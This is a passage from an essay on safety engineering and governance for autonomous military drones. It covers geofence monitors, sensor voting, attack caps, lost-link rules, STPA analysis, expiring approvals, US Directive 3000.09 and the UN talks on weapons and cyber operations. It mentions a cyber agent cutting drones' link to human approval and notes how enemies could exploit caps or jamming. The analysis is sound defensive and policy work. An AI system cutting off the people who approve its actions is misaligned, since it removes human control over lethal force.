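Suppose the drone must stay out of the airspace over a town. At 150 kilometres an hour, or about 42 metres a second, and banking at 45 degrees, it turns in a circle with this radius:

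speed² / gravity = 41.7² / 9.81 ≈ 177 metres

The monitor may take perhaps a second to react, during which the drone flies another 42 metres, and the drone's measured position may be wrong by 100 metres. With the room needed for the turn itself, the backup must start turning the drone about 320 metres before the boundary. A drone flying towards the town therefore couldn't hit a launcher 200 metres outside it, because the backup would turn the drone away first. The monitor also needs its own source of position data, or it will guard the wrong area when the satellite position drifts.

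The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works in a similar way. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot and pulls up. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, credits it with saving more than ten pilots since the US Air Force began installing it in 2014. The rule "don't hit the ground" is easy to define, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. But a simple controller can't recognise a civilian, so it has to enforce substitutes such as a permitted area, a time limit or a maximum number of attacks.

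### Independent sensors and different software

Using different software across systems helps prevent one flaw from defeating them all, but programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult.

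Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to make independent errors. Their value also depends on what the drone does when they disagree. Suppose each sensor mistakes a lorry for a launcher 5% of the time and a launcher for a lorry equally often, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for attacking | Lorries attacked | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a launcher | 5% | 5% |
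| Two sensors must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.73% | 0.73% |

Adding a third sensor prevents most of the missed launchers but nearly triples the attacks on lorries compared with requiring two sensors to agree. The third sensor also adds weight, and if it is a radar, its transmissions can reveal the drone's position.

### Capped responses and lost links

A cap stopped the runaway growth in the alert-level example. A cap on attacks also limits the harm from a single faulty recogniser. If software orders an attack every minute and staff take 15 minutes to notice a fault, they may find 15 wrong attacks. If an officer has to renew permission after every three attacks, at most three wrong attacks will happen before someone checks. But the same limit could leave a base defenceless against thirty incoming missiles, and an enemy who knew the limit could use it up with decoys.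 A cap therefore suits attacks on ground targets better than last-second missile defence.

Besides setting caps, designers have to decide what a drone should do when its link fails. An enemy can exploit any response, but designers can choose a different one for each phase of the mission. A drone might return if it loses contact before reaching the search area, and circle for ten minutes before landing in an empty field if it loses contact afterwards. The safest general rule is that losing a link should never give a drone more authority to attack. The brigade's plan to let drones attack without approval when jammed breaks that rule, but following the rule would let an enemy stop the attack with a jammer. As a compromise, the brigade could let a drone finish an attack that an officer had already approved, but only for a few minutes and within a small area.

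The lost-link response can fail too. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. It was programmed to return if it lost contact, but a software fault prevented this. Operators later regained control.

### STPA and one unsafe command

These safeguards address failures that someone has already thought of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, helps engineers look for others. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and why a controller might give it anyway.

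Take the order "attack", which headquarters sends to a drone. STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Headquarters sends no order while a launcher prepares to fire |
| Given when it causes harm | Headquarters orders an attack on a launcher that another drone has already destroyed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The order arrives after a bus has parked beside the launcher |
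| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The order stays valid after the launcher has driven away |

The farm lorry was hit because headquarters ordered an attack on a launcher that no longer existed. Analysts would ask why headquarters thought the order was right. The two suppliers' distances didn't match, so one launcher looked like two, and the officer's screen didn't show how uncertain the positions were. The officer also approved the second attack without waiting for film of the first, and the drone's rules let it dive at the closest match.

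Each cause of the added risk suggests a requirement. If each reported position can be wrong by up to 100 metres, two reports of one launcher can be up to 200 metres apart, so the software must treat reports within that distance as possibly the same launcher. It must also hold back the second attack until someone has seen the result of the first, and a drone that finds no launcher must not choose another target. When there really are two launchers 180 metres apart, however, the delay gives the second crew a few extra minutes to escape.

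Leveson, who invented STPA, reports that an early use of it on the US missile-defence system found so many paths to an accidental launch that fixing them delayed the work by about six months. In many of those paths, every component worked as intended, so tests of single parts would miss them. STPA can't estimate how likely each path is, and it depends on what the analysts know. They would miss the lorry problem if nobody told them about the two distance limits.

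### Approvals that expire

Some uncertainty will remain after this work. Richard and colleagues propose governing it through approvals with defined expiry conditions and a named owner, borrowing the idea from fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. The decision to field a system would then be revisited when its approval expires.

For the drone group, an approval might last 90 days and cover one version of the target recogniser, used against launchers in open country without snow. It would lapse early if the supplier retrained the recogniser or the brigade connected a new source of data. Before each attack, separate software would check that the target was inside the permitted area, the image was less than five minutes old and no friendly unit was within 500 metres. Such checks work only for conditions that software can measure, and the friendly-unit check depends on the accuracy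 of the brigade's map.

The brigade could also introduce the drones in stages. At first they would only report targets, and officers would compare the reports with other evidence. Next, one company would use them for attacks that an officer approved, and other units would follow only if the results were good. This limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. But officers would learn little from a trial in a quiet sector about how the drones perform under heavy jamming, and the enemy can study the drones before most units have them.

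Expiry can also cause trouble if the supplier updates the recogniser every month, because the brigade will have to ground its drones repeatedly or let someone renew approvals without much checking. Headquarters should also check the expiry date before launch, so that a false satellite time can't make an approval lapse in flight.

A US memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment uses part of this approach. Under the memorandum, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change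 creates a new risk". Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department had issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

The memorandum reasonably treats delay as a risk, since a base waiting for a jammer remains exposed to drones. But it also puts pressure on officials to approve requests, because an official who refuses must give a signed explanation, and one who hasn't answered within 30 days can expect the requester to notify the secretary's office. Much will also depend on what counts as a material change. The automatic jammer that drove friendly drones towards itself could have passed its own safety review and become dangerous only when the brigade's drones arrived, without any change to the jammer.

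Approvals that lapse when a system's behaviour changes also need someone to watch for the change. In October 2026 GAO reported that officials on three of the ten military AI projects it reviewed didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so a sample of ten can't show how common the problem is.

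Another new rule should make changes easier to trace. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI have had to record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to write or test code. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

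Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States isn't a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

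A combined system doesn't fit this process well. Lawyers could approve the drone, the recogniser update and the cyber tool in three separate reviews without considering what happens when the cyber tool cuts the drone's link and the drone then attacks by itself. Planning software may not count as a weapon at all. The law leaves room for a wider review, because "method of warfare" could cover how a force uses the drone, recogniser and cyber tool together. It also isn't limited to physical weapons, and the US Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. In practice, though, the counter-drone memorandum leaves lawyers little time to study other systems nearby, because they should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

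The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to a department summary, designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

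The Pentagon's 2023 guidance requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that it exempts operator-supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the guidance still excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. It would therefore not cover the cyber agent that cut three drones' backup link. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

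A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also told the military to adopt AI faster, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can check.

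CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and software at headquarters could do that by sending orders to simple drones. This seems right to me, since a rule that applied only to the drones would miss the software that makes the decision. But CSIS would include any agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Read literally, that could cover the program that schedules fuel lorries, and senior reviewers would soon have too many systems to examine properly. A narrower test would cover only software that can choose a target, order an attack or remove a person's chance to stop one.

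US targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't include any. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

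### Two sets of UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

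A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, whereas a single objection can block a proposal in the CCW. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Supporters could take a treaty to the General Assembly, as happened with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They would probably get one faster, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join, just as no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

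The draft has also become weaker. The United States and Russia had a requirement for a person to verify targets identified by AI removed, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. They also had the requirements for systems to work "predictably" and "reliably" removed, which testers could have tried to measure.

The CCW already includes measurable safety rules. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A similar rule could limit how long a drone may keep its authority to attack after losing contact. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for mines, which inspectors can test in batches, because a drone's owner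 can change its software after an inspection.

Cyber operations have a separate UN process. Its early expert groups had 15 to 25 member states and met behind closed doors, while the CCW let outside experts and campaigners attend. Vignard noted in 2017 that the cyber groups hadn't discussed human control or weapon reviews, although both were central to the CCW talks. All UN members could join later rounds, and in July 2025 they agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. Its mandate covers how states use computer networks and doesn't include autonomous weapons.

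There are good reasons to keep the cyber and weapons talks separate. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, while much cyber activity is spying or crime outside any war. Outsiders can often examine drone wreckage, but they may never learn who ran a cyber operation. States have been unable to agree on definitions in either forum, and merging the talks would give each government more points to block.

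The argument for linking the CCW talks on autonomous weapons with the cyber talks is that neither may fully cover a system that combines the two. In 2016, CCW members noted that the risks of cyber operations in relation to autonomous weapons needed more attention. A rule requiring human approval for drone attacks offers little protection if a cyber agent can cut off communication with the person who gives that approval. The cyber talks have produced voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime, but these don't address an agent that chooses its own route through a telephone exchange during a war.

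I think fully merging the two sets of talks would probably slow both down. Governments could instead hold joint technical meetings and put the same few requirements into both sets of rules. For example, any system that can attack after losing contact should be tested against a cyberattack on its communications link, and any cyber agent should have limits on which networks it can affect.

### What states might share

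Rivals can sometimes reduce accidents without revealing how their equipment works. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies had to keep their ships a safe distance apart, avoid simulated attacks and use standard signals. They also met every year to discuss incidents. Each captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. Naval officers credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, although relations between the two countries were also improving. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report.

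Promises about software are harder to trust than promises about visible behaviour. If country A says it has capped its automatic alert level at 50, country B can't inspect the code to confirm this, and A could remove the cap in minutes. A rule that uncrewed aircraft stay ten kilometres from a border is easier to check, because B's radar will show any that come closer. Such a rule won't help much with cyber operations, which B may not detect at all.

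Emergency contacts require less disclosure. In 2024, UN members set up a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. If state A's drones fly off course, a phone call could help state B decide whether they are attacking, but only if B believes the caller. An attacker could falsely claim to have lost control, so B would have more reason to believe the claim if the drones also stopped approaching.

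Sharing detailed accident reports works best among people on the same side. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that collects confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Allied forces could do something similar for combined systems. A report on the farm lorry could warn others about the two suppliers' conflicting limits without giving the unit, place or date.

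States will rarely disclose an unrepaired flaw, the signal that triggers an automatic response or what a drone does when it loses contact, because an enemy could use any of these. The brigade would not publish a report on the telephone exchange either, because the report would reveal how the cyber agent reached the radar. Even a good reporting system would therefore collect many reports of mismatched distances and flat batteries, but few of accidents in which a cyber operation changed what a drone did.
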